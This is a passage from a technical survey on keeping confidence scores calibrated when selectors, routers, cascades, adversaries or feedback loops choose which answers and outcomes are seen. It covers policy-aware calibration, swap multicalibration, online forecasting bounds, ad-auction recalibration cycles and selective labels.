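Routing had a similar but less uniform effect. A *think-gate* lets a model answer immediately if its confidence is high and makes it reason at length first if its confidence is low. For 11 of 12 models, answers that went through reasoning were less accurate than other answers with the same final confidence, so the low initial confidence still carried information about the outcome. On tasks that need a lot of computation, the effect can reverse, because low initial confidence picks out the questions where reasoning helps most.

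Many companies will want a threshold rather than a probability, such as a score above which at most 5% of answers are wrong. Zhuang and colleagues certified such thresholds with a statistical test on individual answers, then applied them to best-of-16. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 combinations. When they instead certified the thresholds on answers that best-of-16 had selected, the error rate did not exceed 5% in any combination.

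A threshold that is valid for a whole system can still allow a high error rate on one route. Suppose 90% of accepted answers come directly and 3% of those are wrong, while the other 10% come through reasoning and 23% of those are wrong. The system's overall error rate is then 5%. Zhuang and colleagues found a more extreme case on a set of difficult decisions in Chinese. With a target error rate of 5%, about 28% of the accepted answers that had gone through reasoning were wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each route brought the system's error rate down to 4.6%, but did so by accepting no reasoned answers.

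*Certified by Abstention* (2026) reports the same trend on grade-school mathematics problems. As the number of candidates grew, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target for one verifier and from 0.78 to 1.12 times for another. This evidence is weaker because the calibration sets had only 74 and 122 problems and the procedure often issued no certificate.

### Calibrating on what the selector returns

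The remedy Zhuang and colleagues propose, *policy-aware calibration*, runs the deployed selection rule on labelled questions and fits the correction to the answers it returns. For best-of-N, the correction uses the winner's score, the average score of all candidates and the number of candidates. For gates and cascades, it groups answers by the confidence that decided their route and fits a separate curve to each group. The table gives the reported confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

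| Selection method | Calibrated on individual answers | Policy-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 2 to 32 candidates | +0.8 to +14.6 | −1.2 to +0.3 |
| Think-gate, reasoned answers | up to +16 | −1.5 to +2.1 |
| Cascade, escalated answers | +2.3 to +8.4 | −0.6 to +0.5 |
| Another developer's system, deferred answers | −10.7 to +18.1 | −7.4 to +4.4 |

After the correction, no gap was larger than 2.7 points in any of the 184 settings. The correction helped much less in the other developer's system, which isn't among the 184 and uses a fast model that passes uncertain decisions to a slower one. When Zhuang and colleagues applied the correction to datasets it hadn't been fitted on, overconfidence of up to 6.1 points remained. They warn that it may need refitting if the number of candidates, routing rate, generating model or kind of task changes.

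A short proof shows why the method works. Let T be everything the selector reads besides the answer's own score. If answers with score v are right a fraction v of the time for every value of T, then the score stays calibrated under any selection rule based on v and T. The own-score result is the special case where T is empty. The developer needs to know what information the rule uses, but not the rule itself. In practice the method only approximates the proof's condition, because the average candidate score is a rough summary of T and the fit comes from a finite sample.

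A score can also take the competing candidates into account from the start. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that uses the language model's internal state for all the candidates together and the share of them that agree on the final answer. It was up to 6% more accurate than strong alternatives at picking from 64 candidates on mathematics problems, and its score for the chosen answer was well calibrated after selection. Their tests used a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

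### What routers assume about the other model

Calibration papers about cascades often focus on the small model's score. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a cascade for search queries in a photo-management product, where a small model extracts details such as the camera and lens. Isotonic regression turns the small model's uncertainty into an estimated probability of error, and the cascade sends every query above a threshold to a model three times as large as the small one. The regression reduced the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03 on the calibration data.

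Kotte proves that, among rules that use only this uncertainty, a threshold rule reaches a target accuracy at the lowest cost. The proof assumes that the large model costs more, that the error probabilities are calibrated, and that the large model's accuracy does not depend on which queries it receives. Kotte calls the last assumption the most restrictive, because queries that are hard for the small model may also be hard for the large one.

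The assumption roughly held in this product. The large model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken extractions, was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. But Kotte's cost figures imply that the cascade escalated about 53% of its queries, so the escalated queries make up about half of the full set they are compared with. A router that escalated only the hardest 5% would test the assumption more severely. Zhuang and colleagues measured cascades that escalated 30% of decisions, and found that conventionally calibrated scores were 2.3 to 8.4 points too high on the escalated decisions.

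Kotte reports a cost saving of 31% over using the large model alone, and somewhat lower costs than a conformal router. The calculation omits the cost of running the small model on escalated queries, although the small model has to answer first to produce the score. Including that cost would reduce the saving to about 13%.

A score can also fail when someone changes the system that writes the answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) took a cheap judge, a language model that grades answers, and calibrated it against expensive labels on one system's answers to about 5,000 user prompts. They then applied it to four other systems. The calibration carried over to three of them: a near-copy of the original, a premium model, and a version with different instructions. The fourth gave deliberately unhelpful answers, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on average.

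They recommend auditing every new system by labelling a small sample of its answers and testing whether the average label matches the average calibrated score. If it doesn't, they recommend recalibrating or declining to report a quality level. The audit caught the unhelpful system. However, it checks only the overall average, as multiaccuracy does within a group, so it can miss errors that cancel between high and low scores. A best-of-N selector that keeps the answers the judge scores highest would then be exposed to the errors among the high scores. For auditing purposes, a system with best-of-N added is a new system and needs its own audit.

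### Groups that change with the score

Multicalibration, without any modification, covers some selection rules that use the score. If the firm files only legal answers with a score of at least 90%, the group it selects depends on the predictions. The multicalibration formula already adds up the legal group's errors separately at each score, so ignoring the lower scores can only remove terms. The limit is still ε/γ, where γ is now the share of inputs that are both legal and high-scoring.

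This argument fails when a rule uses different groups at different scores. Suppose answers about contracts with a score of 90% make up 5% of all inputs, and the score is 20 points too high on them. The same is true of tax answers with a score of 60%, and both groups are calibrated at every other score. Each group then adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 to its own total, so the multicalibration error can be as low as 0.01. A firm that sends exactly these two kinds of answer keeps 10% of the inputs, so the ε/γ bound would be 0.10, but the firm's actual error is 0.20.

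Swap multicalibration, which looks for the worst group separately at each score, closes this gap. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define its error, in the notation used here, as

SMC = Σ over v of max over g of |E[g(x)·1{p(x)=v}·(v − y)]|

SMC differs from MC only in that the search for the worst group happens inside the sum. In the example, SMC is at least 0.02, and dividing by γ = 0.10 gives the correct limit of 0.20.

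Gopalan and colleagues argue that swap multicalibration is about as hard to achieve as ordinary multicalibration. The known algorithms check one confidence value at a time for a badly calibrated group, so they already produce swap-multicalibrated scores. Suitably rounding the values of a multicalibrated score also works, but the error is larger. For groups defined by linear functions, *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) reduced the number of examples needed from about 1/ε¹⁰ to 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that is 3.2 million examples instead of 10 trillion. The d/ε³ figure from the last section is lower still when the number of dimensions, d, is small.

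Best-of-N also fits this framework. Let x be a question together with one candidate answer. The other N − 1 candidates are independent draws that depend only on the question, and a candidate with score v is selected if they all score below v. For each v, the probability of this is a function of the question. If the class contains all these functions and SMC is at most ε, the calibration error on the selected answers is at most Nε, because the selector keeps one candidate in N. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.16 with 16 candidates and 0.32 with 32.

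That guarantee is weak for large N, and the class has to contain functions that describe how the model's scores vary from question to question. In the easy-and-hard example, including "easy question" as a group would be enough. The score would then have to be 90% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and adding candidates could not make it miscalibrated. When the developer can't tell from a question's text how hard it is, that information has to come from the rivals, as it does in policy-aware calibration.

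### Calibration for the action a score leads to

Many users only need the score to be right on average over the cases where they take the same action. Suppose the firm files answers unread if they score 80% or more. Half of the filed answers score 80% and half score 100%, and the model gets 90% of each half right. The firm expects 10% of filed answers to be wrong, and 10% are. A stricter firm that files only answers scoring 95% or more expects no errors, but 10% of its filed answers are wrong too.

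*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced *decision calibration*, the property that protects the first firm. The developer picks a set of loss functions, which describe how much each mistake harms a user, and a set of rules that turn predictions into actions. For every combination of the two, the average loss a user would compute from the predictions must equal the average loss the user actually incurs. A user whose loss function is in the set can then take the action that looks best according to the prediction, knowing that this works at least as well as any other rule in the set and what the average loss will be. The stricter firm isn't protected because its rule wasn't in the set.

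Decision calibration has the greatest advantage over full calibration when there are many possible outcomes. For a model that assigns probabilities to C skin diseases, full calibration takes a number of labelled examples that grows exponentially with C. If doctors choose among a limited number of treatments, decision calibration takes only a polynomial number. The gain is smaller with a single confidence score. Zhao and colleagues show that calibrating the model's confidence in its top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept that answer or decline it at a fixed cost.

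One predictor can serve many users in this way. According to *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), acting on decision-calibrated forecasts at face value is the best policy in the worst case that the calibration still allows, and this holds simultaneously for every user the forecasts cover. Noarov and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, extend the idea to predictions made round by round. Their forecasts are unbiased on each of a list of chosen events, such as a particular user taking a particular action.

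These results depend on the loss function. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang and Wu, 2025) shows that for nonlinear losses, even checking decision calibration takes more data as the dimension of the problem grows, if users switch abruptly between actions. The amount of data needed no longer grows with dimension if users near the switching point choose at random, with probabilities that change smoothly.

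Decision calibration covers only users who know about the input only from the prediction. It doesn't cover a lawyer who also reads the question, and Zhao and colleagues refer such cases to multicalibration. Nor does it cover a router that also consults a second model. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes a stronger condition, cross-calibration, which requires forecasts to be unbiased for each combination of the user's action and the action another policy would take. This would cover the router if the developer had included the second model's decisions among the listed policies.

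### Training the selector instead

A developer who controls the selector can also keep the score unchanged and choose which inputs to use it on. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (*Calibrated Selective Classification*, 2022) call a score *selectively calibrated* if it is calibrated on the inputs the selector accepts. They train a separate network to reject inputs on which the score is likely to be misleading, while accepting at least a set share of all inputs.

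Selecting for calibration is different from rejecting uncertain cases. In one of their examples, a model estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan. A selector that aims for accuracy would prefer patients whose outcome is nearly certain, but radiologists need the least help with those patients. A selector that aims for calibration can accept a patient with an estimated risk of 30%, as long as about 30% of such patients develop cancer.

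Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on artificially altered data to expose it to unfamiliar conditions before deployment. On image classification and lung cancer risk, it reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard methods such as keeping the most confident predictions. They don't guarantee a similar improvement under new kinds of change in the data. The protection also applies only to the selector and score used together, so the score may be as misleading as before if a customer applies their own best-of-N rule to the accepted answers.

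## Inputs chosen one at a time by an adversary who watches

The selectors discussed so far follow a rule that stays the same while the score is in use, and the developer fits the score once, on a fixed sample. An opponent can instead probe the system, note where it is overconfident and send more inputs of that kind, so the rule changes during use. Work on the *online setting* allows for such opponents and also lets the forecaster learn from every round.

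### The rules of the game

The game lasts T rounds. In the version that Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) use in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, each round goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary picks an input x, knowing all earlier inputs, forecasts and outcomes.
2. The forecaster assigns a probability to each confidence value it might report.
3. The adversary, who may look at these probabilities, settles the outcome y.
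4. The forecaster draws its confidence p at random using the probabilities from step 2, and then sees y.

If y is whether a language model's answer is right, an adversary who knows the model's weak spots determines y by choosing the question. It can do this in step 1 because anyone who knows the forecaster's method and the history can work out step 2 in advance.

The error is the MC formula with a sum over rounds in place of the average:

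MCerr = max over g of Σ over v of |Σ over rounds with p = v of g(x)·(v − y)|

An MCerr of 10,000 after a million rounds therefore corresponds to an MC of 0.01.

In this setting, the chance of each outcome given the input can change. If the law firm starts sending only the questions on which its two associates disagree, an online forecaster lowers its forecasts on legal questions as the wrong answers come in.

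### Why the forecaster has to toss a coin

If the forecaster doesn't randomize, the adversary can make the outcome positive exactly when the forecast is below one half. Every forecast of 30% is then followed by a positive outcome, an error of 70 points, and every forecast of 80% by a negative one, an error of 80 points. The forecaster does best by saying 50% every time, which is off by 50 points. Errors at any one forecast value all have the same sign, so they never cancel, and the average ECE is at least 0.5 however long the game lasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, trace this result to 1985 papers by Oakes and Dawid.

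Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can drive its average calibration error toward zero against every adversary, provided the adversary can't see the random draw before settling the outcome. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

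Hart's own proof is short. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including how it randomizes, it could calculate the chance of a positive outcome in each round and report that chance, rounded to a grid. Its forecasts would then be calibrated, up to rounding and luck. So every adversary strategy has a good reply. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to finite games where both sides may randomize, then implies that a single randomized strategy gives the same guarantee against every adversary, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which one it faces. The proof shows that this strategy exists but doesn't give a way to compute it.

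### An algorithm that can be run

*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta et al., 2021) gives an explicit method for many groups, and *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov et al., 2022) rederives it more simply. The method divides the confidence scale into n bands, say ten bands of 10 points, and keeps a running total S of outcome minus forecast for every combination of group and band. A positive S means that forecasts in that band have been too low for that group.

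1. When an input arrives, find the groups it belongs to.
2. For each band, add up e^(ηS) − e^(−ηS) over those groups, where η is a small fixed number. Call the result C. Because of the exponentials, the groups with the largest errors dominate C.
3. If C is positive in every band, report 100%. If it is negative in every band, report 0%.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring bands where C has opposite signs (or is zero in one of them). Toss a weighted coin between the border of the two bands and a value just below it, choosing the weights so that the average of C is zero.
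5. See the outcome and update the totals.

Step 3 is safe because an outcome can't exceed 100%, so that forecast can only reduce the totals that are too high. The coin matters in step 4. Suppose C is +3 in the band from 40% to 50% and −1 in the band from 50% to 60%. The forecaster reports 49.9% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If the outcome is positive, a 49.9% forecast makes the lower band worse by about 0.5, which counts as 3 × 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.375 on average. A 50% forecast improves the upper band by 0.5, which counts as 1 × 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375. A negative outcome reverses both effects. Either way the expected change is close to zero, so the adversary gains almost nothing from its choice. An adversary who saw the coin would choose a positive outcome after 49.9% and a negative one after 50%, so whichever band the forecast fell in would get worse.

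The coin changes the score by only a tenth of a point here, so a user who repeats a question hoping for a luckier draw gains very little.

Lee and colleagues prove that the expected average error, for the worst combination of group and band, is at most

1/(rn) + 4·√(ln(2|G|n)/T)

where 1/(rn) is the distance between the two values in step 4. With a million rounds, 1,000 groups, ten bands and a distance of 0.001, the limit is about 0.014. With a million groups it would be about 0.017.

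These limits apply to one band at a time, and the errors of ten bands could add up to 0.14. Using n narrower bands reduces the rounding error to about 1/n, but the sum of the bands' errors over T rounds grows like n/√T. The best compromise is an n near T^(1/4), which gives a total average error near T^(−1/4), or 0.03 for a million rounds before constants and logarithms. Two later papers, *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* and *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ1-Multicalibration* (2025), improved this to T^(−1/3), or 0.01. The second also has a version for classes too large to list.

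### Where T^(2/3) comes from

The exponent follows from Hart's reversed game, in which the forecaster knows the true chance in each round. If it reported that chance exactly, it might never use the same value twice. Each value would then be compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the errors would not cancel. So the forecaster rounds to one of m values, which adds an error of up to about 1/m per round, or T/m over T rounds.

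Rounding to fewer values also reduces the noise. If the forecaster uses each value about T/m times, the number of positive outcomes at that value typically differs from its expectation by about √(T/m). Over m values, this adds up to about √(mT). The rounding error and the noise are equal when m is T^(1/3), and both are then T^(2/3).

Hart's version has exact constants, 1/(2m) for rounding and at most ½√(m/T) for noise. For a million rounds:

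| Confidence values (m) | Rounding error | Noise | Average error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

According to *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds. The argument works for each group separately, so it also covers multicalibration, with an extra factor that grows with √(log|G|).

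This is the same exponent as for multicalibration in the batch setting, where the data are a fixed random sample, so an adversary who watches every move doesn't raise the exponent. Plain calibration needs only 1/ε² examples in the batch setting, but strictly more against an adversary.

### Three groups that force the rate

The rounding argument does not settle whether a forecaster could do better by reporting something other than the rounded truth. In plain calibration this can help, because new errors can cancel earlier ones. Suppose the 50% forecasts have had 30 more positive outcomes than they should. When the true chance in a round is 49%, the forecaster can report 50% anyway. Each such round reduces the surplus by 0.01 on average, so 3,000 of them remove it.

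*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), from January 2026, shows that it doesn't help against three prediction-dependent groups. In the hard case, the input x is itself the true chance of a positive outcome, and it cycles through a grid of values between 25% and 75%. The groups compare the forecast with x:

- The overshoot group contains the rounds where the forecast is above x by at least a small margin.
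- The undershoot group contains those where it is below x by at least that margin.
- The honest group contains the rest.

If the forecaster tries the trick with the 50% forecasts, its 3,000 false reports all land in the overshoot group. Their errors have the same sign on average and add up to about 30. The original surplus of 30 stays in the honest group, where nothing offsets it.

The proof chooses a margin proportional to T^(−1/3). If the forecasts miss the truth by at least that much in a fixed share of the T rounds, either the overshoots or the undershoots add up to an error on the order of T^(2/3). If most forecasts are honest, noise in the outcomes produces an error of the same order. With a million rounds and a grid of about 50 chances, each chance comes up around 20,000 times, and the number of positive outcomes typically differs from its expectation by about 54. These differences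 total about 2,700 over the whole grid, or an average error near 0.003 per round. The forecaster can't avoid this error by choosing when to be honest, because the proof also covers forecasters who make that choice each round after seeing the earlier outcomes.

This construction uses only three groups, which don't overlap. The adversary fixes the inputs and the chances in advance, without watching the forecasts or outcomes, and tells the forecaster the exact chance each time. A forecaster who repeats that chance gives users the best possible forecast, but still has an MCerr of order T^(2/3). So the theorem limits how closely forecasts can match the outcomes that happened to occur, not how useful the forecasts are.

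Groups like these occur in practice. For example, if x is a second model's score, a router selects the overshoot group by keeping the questions on which the first model is more confident than the second.

### Groups that read only the input

A short list of groups isn't enough to force the higher rate if the groups depend only on the input. The forecaster can run a separate plain calibration method for each combination of groups, which increases the calibration error by at most a constant factor, though that constant doubles with every group added. This doesn't work when the groups also depend on the prediction, because the forecaster would have to know its forecast before choosing a method.

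The second theorem in *Optimal Lower Bounds* uses a list of groups that grows with the length of the game, reaching about log³T groups after T rounds. For a million rounds, that is a few thousand groups, ignoring constants. The true chances again run along a grid, and the groups are patterns of blocks scattered over it. As in the staircase proof for the batch setting, the groups ensure that the total distance between forecasts and true chances is at most about log T times the MCerr.

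A forecaster with a small MCerr therefore has to stay close to the truth, which requires many different values. The rest of the proof shows that the noise then adds up to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, however the forecaster distributes the rounds among those values. Known algorithms match this rate.

### How much easier plain calibration is

Without groups, nobody knows the exact rate. The classical upper bound of T^(2/3) stood for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent in 2025 by a tiny amount that they didn't specify. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit number in October 2026. From the other side, Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no forecaster can do better than T^0.528, and Dagan and colleagues raised this to T^0.54389. The averages below are for a million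 rounds and leave out constants and logarithms:

| Bound | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration, upper and lower | T^0.6667 | 0.0100 |
| Plain calibration, upper (Dai and Fishelson) | T^0.6629 | 0.0095 |
| Plain calibration, lower (Dagan and colleagues) | T^0.5439 | 0.0018 |

The proven advantage of plain calibration is about 5% at this length, though the true advantage could be much larger.

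These results rely on a board game that formalizes the cancelling trick. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other erases any minuses to its left and any pluses to its right, then writes a plus or a minus in it. A plus marks a confidence value that has been too low so far. If the true chance in a later round lies to the left of that value, the forecaster can report the value again and remove the surplus, as with the 50% forecasts. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the lower the calibration error.

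The proofs by Dagan and colleagues and by Dai and Fishelson both use Hart's reversal of the game, so they don't give an efficient forecaster. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) gives one whose calibration error also grows more slowly than T^(2/3). The forecaster's running time grows a little faster than T^3.5, so a million rounds takes more than 10²¹ steps.

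The forecaster doesn't need to randomize under a less strict error measure, the *calibration distance*, which is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. If an adversary makes the outcome positive whenever the forecast is below one half and negative otherwise, a forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% gets alternating outcomes. The ECE is about 0.5, but moving every forecast by 0.1 percentage points, to 50%, would make them all calibrated. In 2025, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a deterministic method that keeps the distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T rounds, or at most about 0.002 per round over a million rounds.

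Ji and Gu proved in 2026 that no forecaster can improve on this rate. Their adversary tilts the odds in whichever direction the forecaster has already been wrong. Once the surplus or shortfall reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end so the gap can never close.

A small calibration distance is useful to users whose behaviour changes gradually with the score, but it does little for a firm with a sharp cut-off. If the firm in the example files every answer that scores above 50%, it files only those scored 50.1%, all of which are wrong.

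### Sequences that are easier than the worst case

A method built for the worst case may be needlessly imprecise for most users, who aren't trying to break its confidence scores. A May 2026 method by Huang and colleagues adjusts its grid of confidence values as it runs. It starts with the whole scale as one interval and reports the midpoint, 50%. After using an interval of width w about L/w² times, where L is a logarithmic factor, it splits the interval in half. By then, rounding adds as much error as noise does, so a finer grid starts to improve accuracy.

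If the true chance stays near 70%, forecasts far from 70% soon build up a visible error and the method stops using them. Only the intervals around 70% keep splitting, so the method ends up with few values and little noise. In the worst case it splits everywhere and is back at T^(2/3). Nobody has to tell it which case it is in. For a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms:

| How the true chance behaves | Total error | Average error |
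|---|---|---|
| Constant | √T | 0.001 |
| Constant on each of 10 stretches | √(10T) | 0.003 |
| Constant on each of 100 stretches | √(100T) | 0.010 |
| Changes every round, on average 1 point from a fixed value | √T + (0.01·T²)^(1/3) | 0.003 |
| No pattern | T^(2/3) | 0.010 |

The first four rows are for plain calibration. With groups, the chance may jump in every round as long as the jumps can be accounted for by group membership. If inputs fall into four risk levels, and the class has groups for "elevated or worse", "high or worse" and "critical", the average error is again about 0.003. To keep the forecaster at the worst-case rate, an adversary must change its behaviour about a hundred times in a million rounds, in ways that group membership doesn't account for.

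Adapting matters more when there are several possible outcomes, as when a forecaster gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. The October follow-up, *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026), covers this case. With k options, the worst-case total error over T rounds is T^(k/(k+1)), so with ten options the average error after a million rounds is about 0.28. The average falls to about 0.003 if the true probabilities stay constant, and to about 0.02 if they are always some mixture of two fixed sets of probabilities.

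### What an average over rounds leaves open

All these bounds apply to the rounds actually played. As with ε/γ, rare groups get little protection. A bound of 10,000 on total error allows an average error of 0.05 on a group with 200,000 rounds and any error at all on one with 10,000. The adversary now controls γ during the game and can keep a group rare on purpose. With the figures used earlier for the method of Lee and colleagues, the bound allows any error on groups that appear fewer than about 13,600 times in a million rounds.

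An adversary can also save its effort for one question, such as one about the developer's servers. A wrong answer there with 99% confidence adds only 0.99 to a total error that may be as high as 10,000 after a million rounds. A longer game lowers the average error but raises the permitted total, which grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds.

A good record also doesn't mean that the next forecast is informative. A randomizing forecaster ends up predicting about 50% every round against the adversary who aims for the opposite of each forecast. It is calibrated because about half of the outcomes are positive, but its users learned nothing from it, even though the adversary knew each outcome in advance.

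Finally, step 4 of the game assumes that the forecaster sees every outcome. For the law firm, this means somebody checks every answer. If the firm's lawyers check only the answers that score below 90%, the running totals for the top band never change, and the method can't correct a 95% score that has become too high.

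## When the confidence score decides which data are collected

The law firm checks only answers that score below 90%, so the score determines which outcomes anyone sees. Many systems contain this kind of loop. The developer uses the score to select inputs, collects labels for them, and uses those labels to correct the score. Each correction changes which inputs are selected next, so the developer never has a fixed sample to calibrate against.

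### Two ads and no correct forecast

*On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) studies this loop in search advertising at Google. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine multiplies each bid by the forecast chance of a click to estimate what showing the ad is worth. In the paper's simpler model, showing an ad costs 1, and the engine shows every ad with an estimated worth of at least 1. An existing system gives each ad a coarse raw score, and the developer has to translate each score into a click probability. The forecast is calibrated if it equals the average click rate of the ads that it causes the engine to show.

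Suppose two ads have the same raw score, so they must share a forecast. The first has a click rate of 0.7 and a bid of 4, and the second has a click rate of 0.1 and a bid of 2. An ad appears if its bid times the forecast is at least 1, so the first appears when the forecast is at least 0.25 and the second when it is at least 0.5.

| Forecast | Ads shown | Observed click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Both | 0.4 |
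| From 0.25 up to 0.5 | First only | 0.7 |
| Below 0.25 | None | No data |

If the developer starts with a forecast of 0.7, the engine shows both ads and observes a click rate of 0.4. The developer corrects the forecast to 0.4, the second ad disappears, and the click rate rises to 0.7. Correcting the forecast to 0.7 brings the second ad back, and the cycle repeats forever. Every forecast that leads the engine to show an ad is wrong. More data wouldn't help, because the developer already measures every click rate exactly in this example.

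McMahan and Muralidharan suggest studying randomized forecasts. In the online game of the last section, randomizing protected the forecaster because the adversary had to choose the outcome before the coin toss. But the auction chooses which ads to show after the toss, using the forecast it produced. However the developer randomizes, any forecast of 0.5 or more is at least 0.1 too high, and any lower forecast that shows an ad is more than 0.2 too low. A check that groups nearby forecasts could miss these errors. If the developer alternates between 0.499 and 0.5, the engine shows three ads every two rounds and gets 1.5 clicks on average, so a bin containing both forecasts has a click rate of 50%.

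The most profitable forecast here is wrong. An ad's value is its click rate times its bid, minus the cost of 1, so the first ad earns 1.8 and the second loses 0.8. The engine earns the most by showing only the first, which requires a forecast below 0.5 for an ad that people click 70% of the time.

### Stable forecasts that earn little

Other sets of ads have too many calibrated forecasts instead of none. Take four ads with the same raw score, click rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and bids of 10, 6.67, 5 and 4. Each forecast below matches the click rate that it produces:

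| Forecast | Ads shown | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | First | 0 |
| 0.15 | First two | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | First three | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | All four | 1.43 |

Recalibration can't move the developer from one row to a better one. A developer who starts at 0.12 observes a click rate of 0.10 and stays at 0.10, showing one ad that earns nothing, while one who starts at 0.9 goes straight to 0.25. If ten search queries each have four such ads and their own raw score, there are 4¹⁰ calibrated combinations, or about a million.

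Recalibration can also make a profitable forecast worse. Suppose one ad has a click rate of 0.5 and a bid of 2, another 100 ads always get a click and have bids of 1.9, and another 100 never get a click and have bids of 1.8. With a forecast of 0.54, the engine shows the first 101 ads and earns 90. But the observed click rate is 99.5%, so the developer raises the forecast. The engine then also shows the 100 ads that never get a click, and it loses 10 overall. The click rate across all 201 ads is 50%, so the developer lowers the forecast to 0.5. Now the engine shows only the first ad, which gets clicks half the time, so the forecast is calibrated but the engine earns nothing.

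In all these examples, the bid carries information about clicks that the raw score lacks. McMahan and Muralidharan prove that if ads with the same raw score have the same average click rate at every bid and for every query, selection leaves that average unchanged. Forecasting it is then both calibrated and as profitable as any other translation of the raw scores. Scores were protected from best-of-N selection under the same condition, that anything the selector uses besides the score adds no information about the outcome. McMahan and Muralidharan consider the condition strong but realistic, since click predictors usually take the query into account and advertisers know less about clicks than the search engine does. A company can test whether it holds by randomly changing the mix of ads shown.

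When the condition fails, a finer score may restore it. If the developer treats each bid as a group and multicalibrates the forecasts, the first ad in the original example gets a forecast of 0.7 and the second gets 0.1. The engine shows only the first, and the cycle stops. But the second ad never appears again, so the developer won't have the data to detect a later rise in its click rate, even to 0.6.

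### Tasks that an agent declines

An agent that attempts only tasks it is likely to complete can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it attempts a task when its confidence is at least 50%. If it is overconfident on a type of task, its failures bring the score down, but if its confidence is too low, it declines and gets no outcomes that could correct the score. An agent might rate database migrations at 30% because an earlier version failed at them, although the current version would succeed 80% of the time. Its scores on the tasks it attempts could be perfectly calibrated throughout.

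This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so diagnostic accuracy measured on those patients may not hold for the others.

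*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. A patient who skips the test either has the disease or doesn't, and someone could still find out. A declined task is more like a refused loan, which nobody repays or defaults on. Even if another worker later completes the task, that doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded.

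Retraining on the available outcomes doesn't solve the problem. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) consider a bank that lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above a cut-off. If its first rule turns away a group of profitable borrowers, its data contain nothing about them, so a new rule that keeps rejecting them earns just as much on the recorded loans as one that accepts them. At least one of the rules that look best on the data is therefore worse than the best available rule.

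*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) extends this to repeated retraining. When each fixed cut-off rule in a series is trained on data collected under the earlier ones, the series can fail to reach the best rule, even if the best rule is also a cut-off. In an example with credit scores, starting with a cautious cut-off of 650 or more led to essentially useless decisions, however much data the lender collected.

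Statisticians often correct for selection by reweighting the data, as in propensity scoring. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection* (2022) tested this correction in simulations. A perfectly calibrated model appeared to overestimate risk when selection favoured patients with negative outcomes, and to underestimate it when selection favoured patients with positive outcomes. Reweighting recovered the true calibration curve in both cases.

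However, reweighting can't help with kinds of cases that are entirely missing from the data, such as migrations the agent never attempts. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels for reasons that don't depend on hidden variables. They propose supplementing the labeled data with cases where experts consistently make the same decision. One can also predict the missing outcomes from the observed ones, but this adds an assumption that can't be checked against the data. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that without further assumptions, the labels don't even determine a model's average loss over the full population.

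### What random attempts buy

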